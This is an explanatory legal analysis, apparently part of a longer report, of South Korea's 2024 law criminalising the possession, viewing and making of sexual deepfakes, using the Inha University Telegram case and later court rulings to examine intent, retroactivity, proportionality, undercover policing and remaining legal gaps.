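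Forwarding the pictures to a different room was already a crime before the amendment. Yoo went to prison under the old law for forwarding fakes and stalking. The amendment raised the maximum prison sentence for forwarding from five years to seven.

A third man saves the pictures on his phone. This was not an offence before the amendment, but he now faces up to three years in prison. A fourth man, who opens the pictures in the room but never downloads them, faces the same maximum. The separate ban on viewing matters in his case because courts define possession as keeping something under one's own control, which may not cover looking at a file on somebody else's server. Viewing will probably be harder to prove than possession, though, because it may leave little trace, while a saved file stays on the phone.

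The last man opens a link without knowing where it leads. Before October 2024, he committed no offence. Under the ordinary rules on criminal intent, he still commits none if he leaves when he realises what he is looking at. If he keeps watching, he is in the same position as the fourth man.

### Viewing before October 2024

The new offence does not apply to members of the Inha room who watched the fakes but stopped before 16 October 2024. Under Article 1 of the Criminal Act, courts judge conduct by the law in force at the time, and viewing ends when the person closes the video. If the Inha student whom police released only looked at the fakes, as he said, prosecutors still cannot charge him for it.

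Possession is different because it continues for as long as the person keeps the files. 대법원 (2026), a Supreme Court judgment of 30 April 2026, concerns a man who stored 195 sexual fakes between May 2019 and December 2020. According to the charge, he had made at least one of them himself, from a photograph of a woman in his year at university. Investigators seized the files on 16 December 2024, two months after the new offence took effect.

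The appeal court had acquitted him of possessing the files because it thought prosecutors needed to show that he had done something new after the law changed to maintain or strengthen his control over them. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back to the lower court. It held that he could not be punished for the years before 16 October 2024, but that simply continuing to keep the files after that date was enough.

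Under the 2024 amendment, a man who saved one picture from the Inha room in 2023 and knowingly left it on his phone may be guilty, while a man who watched every day until the room closed is not. That seems unfair given the harm each did, but it follows from the ban on retroactive punishment. The first man could also have avoided the offence by deleting the picture in the three weeks between the vote and promulgation.

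### The dispute over "knowingly"

The committee's version of the bill punished people who "knowingly" possessed or viewed the material. The opposition, which held a parliamentary majority, proposed deleting the word, and the assembly approved the amendment before passing the bill. Some press reports did not reflect the change. *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024) still described the new offence as applying to people who knowingly viewed deepfakes.

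The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment* reports that supporters of the word "knowingly" feared that, without it, courts would punish people who had not realised what they were storing. Opponents said it would conflict with existing law and legal terminology. They had a point, because the offence of possessing or watching illicitly filmed footage does not contain the word. If only one of two nearly identical offences explicitly required knowledge, lawyers could argue that the other did not require it.

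Another worry was that, in practice, the word "knowingly" would give suspects an easy excuse. The police official who spoke to The Asia Business Daily in 2022 said that most viewers claimed they could hardly tell the videos were fake.

People who do not know that a video is a deepfake almost certainly cannot be punished, although the newspaper concluded from the deletion that they now can be. Under Article 13 of the Criminal Act, a person unaware of the facts that make up an offence is not punishable unless a statute makes a special exception, and Article 14-2 makes none. In its 2026 judgment, the Supreme Court also described the possession offence as beginning when someone starts to keep the material knowing that it is a false video. That description fits the general rule, although the court was not deciding a dispute about knowledge, since the defendant had allegedly made some of the material.

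Deleting "knowingly" may have changed how certain a viewer has to be that the pictures are fakes. Korean courts accept a weaker form of intent, in which a person realises that something may well be true and goes ahead anyway. If the word had stayed, defence lawyers could have argued that suspicion was not enough. Without it, a member who suspects that the pictures are fakes and keeps looking is easier to convict.

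The excuse that a video looked real is also weaker than it sounds. A viewer who thought he was watching real footage shared without the woman's consent believed he was committing a different crime with the same maximum penalty. He has a better defence if he thought it was ordinary pornography, which adults in South Korea may legally watch, but that claim would be hard to believe from someone in a room whose title named a woman and her university.

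### Privacy and proportionality

Some objections to the amendment concern its breadth. In a 2025 article that 백 and 박 summarise, Jeong Kyung-hwan argues that AI image tools also have legitimate creative uses, and that the state should define more precisely which expression it treats as abuse. He wants clearer rules on what counts as synthesis and on whether viewers must be able to identify the victim. He also wants courts to distinguish each contributor's responsibility when several people work on one fake.

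Article 14-2 already excludes someone who edits a photograph with the subject's consent or makes a satirical picture with no sexual content. But "sexual desire or shame" is a vague test, and the law depends on it more to separate crimes from lawful pictures now that the purpose of distribution is no longer required.

The privacy objection is harder to answer, because a man who makes a fake and never shows it to anyone has arguably harmed nobody, and police can usually discover it only by searching his devices. One reply is that the picture may not stay private, since he can leak it, lose his phone or use the file as a threat. 백 and 박 also describe the anxiety of women who do not know whether such images of them exist or who has them. That reply does not cover a woman who never learns of the picture. In her case, the argument has to be that making it is itself a wrong. Han takes this view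 and proposes that the law expressly protect a person's right not to be sexually objectified against their will.

The amendment also raises a question of proportion, because making and distributing carry the same seven-year maximum. Someone who makes one fake for himself faces the same maximum sentence as someone who posts it to a room of 1,200 accounts. The old law also set equal maximums, but it punished making a fake only if the maker intended to distribute it. In the amendment's defence, neither offence has a minimum sentence unless the offender distributes for profit, and a judge can impose a fine. The viewing offence also has no minimum, unlike the law on material showing minors.

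South Korea has gone further than many countries by punishing possession and viewing. The foreign laws on adult deepfakes that 백 and 박 describe mostly punish distribution. In 2023, Texas made producing adult deepfakes a crime punishable by up to one year in jail.

### Undercover investigation of crimes against adults

A broader offence helps only if police can find the offender. Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* shows that in 2023 police suspended 55 of 144 Article 14-2 cases (38 percent), compared with 11 percent for digital sex crimes as a whole. In 52 of the 55, the reason for suspension concerned the suspect, which usually means that police could not find him.

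Shin and Lim (2024), in *Over 1,400 busted as police go undercover in war on deepfake porn*, describe the two undercover methods that police could use at the time, both only for crimes against minors. Officers could collect evidence without revealing that they were police if a senior investigator at a higher-level police office approved. To assume a false identity, such as that of a buyer, they needed a request from prosecutors and permission from a court.

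Police had caught 1,415 people in 515 such investigations since September 2021. That total very likely covers both deepfakes and other digital sex crimes against minors. Shin and Lim describe these as deepfake cases, but they cannot all be, because police counted only 283 deepfake suspects from 2021 to 2023 and 506 in the first ten months of 2024.

*Undercover probes of digital sex crimes permitted* (2024) reported that parliament voted on 14 November 2024 to extend both undercover methods to digital sex crimes against adults, with 272 of the 273 members present in favour. The powers took effect on 4 June 2025. Officers can now begin an undercover investigation without prior approval in urgent cases.

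Lee Keun-woo, a law professor at Gachon University, had compared undercover work on Telegram to patrolling a high-crime area, and argued that police should not wait for victims to report. Lee Chang-hyun of Hankuk University of Foreign Studies wanted tighter limits on its methods and scope because of the risk to the rights of victims and others. The new law restricts how police may use the evidence and provides for oversight by parliament and the National Police Commission. Those controls matter more now that police can use the powers in many more cases, but they mostly apply after an officer has entered a room and read the messages there.

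The new powers could not have contributed to the fifteen arrests in the Inha case, because police announced the arrests two months before the powers took effect. It is also unclear whether the powers would have solved the case sooner, since an officer in the room would have seen much the same anonymous accounts as the graduate did. But an officer could have started in 2023, and a victim would not have had to spend months looking at fakes of herself.

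### Prosecutions since the amendment

The police totals for false-video offences do not show how many involved only possession or viewing. The man in the Supreme Court case also faced charges of selling and distributing sexual exploitation material of minors, so possession of the fakes was a small part of the case against him. This may become the usual pattern, with police finding saved fakes on a phone they seized for another reason.

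A 2026 case shows the effect of removing the purpose requirement. On 9 September 2026 the Seoul Northern District Court sentenced a 30-year-old international student to 18 months in prison for making 1,141 sexual fakes of seven people, some of them colleagues in his university laboratory. Park (2026) reports in *International student gets 18 months for creating 1,100 deepfakes of colleagues* that he made the files with AI over six months and that the court found no evidence that he had distributed any of them. It convicted him of habitually producing false videos. Before October 2024, prosecutors would have had to prove that he meant to distribute the files, and he might well have been acquitted.

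The judge called his conduct "particularly serious". She counted in his favour that he had confessed and shown remorse, had no criminal record and had not distributed the deepfakes. He had also deposited 7 million won with the court for each victim, but they refused the money. The sentence was half of what prosecutors had asked for and about a seventh of the maximum for habitual making, so the court evidently treated private making as less serious than the maximum allows for.

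Both sides appealed. At a hearing on 17 November, prosecutors again asked for three years in prison, while the defence pointed to the deposits and the lack of distribution, according to 김 (2026), in *[속보] 동료 얼굴로 딥페이크 1000개 이상 만든 中 유학생⋯징역 3년 구형*. The appeal court is due to rule on 15 December 2026.

### What the law still misses

Article 14-2 applies to anyone who alters a recording of a real person. 백 and 박 warn that it therefore does not cover an AI-generated sexual image that resembles a particular woman but was made without an original picture of her. She could suffer the same harm, and the maker could use the image to threaten her.

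For now this gap probably matters more for celebrities than for students. An AI system may have learned a famous singer's face from its training data, but to produce a convincing likeness of an unknown student, the user would normally have to supply her photographs, and the article would then cover him. Even if he supplied none, a prosecutor might argue that the photographs in the training data are the originals, though the user did not edit those himself.

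The other gap requires no AI. Someone posts a woman's ordinary photograph and personal details next to a sex video of somebody else, so that viewers assume she is the person in the video. According to 백 and 박, this is not punishable under Article 14-2, and they call for a change in the law or in how courts interpret it. The difficulty is that the poster alters neither the photograph nor the video.

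He may still be guilty of defamation or of distributing obscene material online, but the obscenity offence carries at most a year in prison or a fine of 10 million won. 백 and 박 write that these posts can do at least as much harm as a composite, because they usually show the woman's face clearly and include her personal details. Strangers who believe the posts can then contact her, as happened at Inha.
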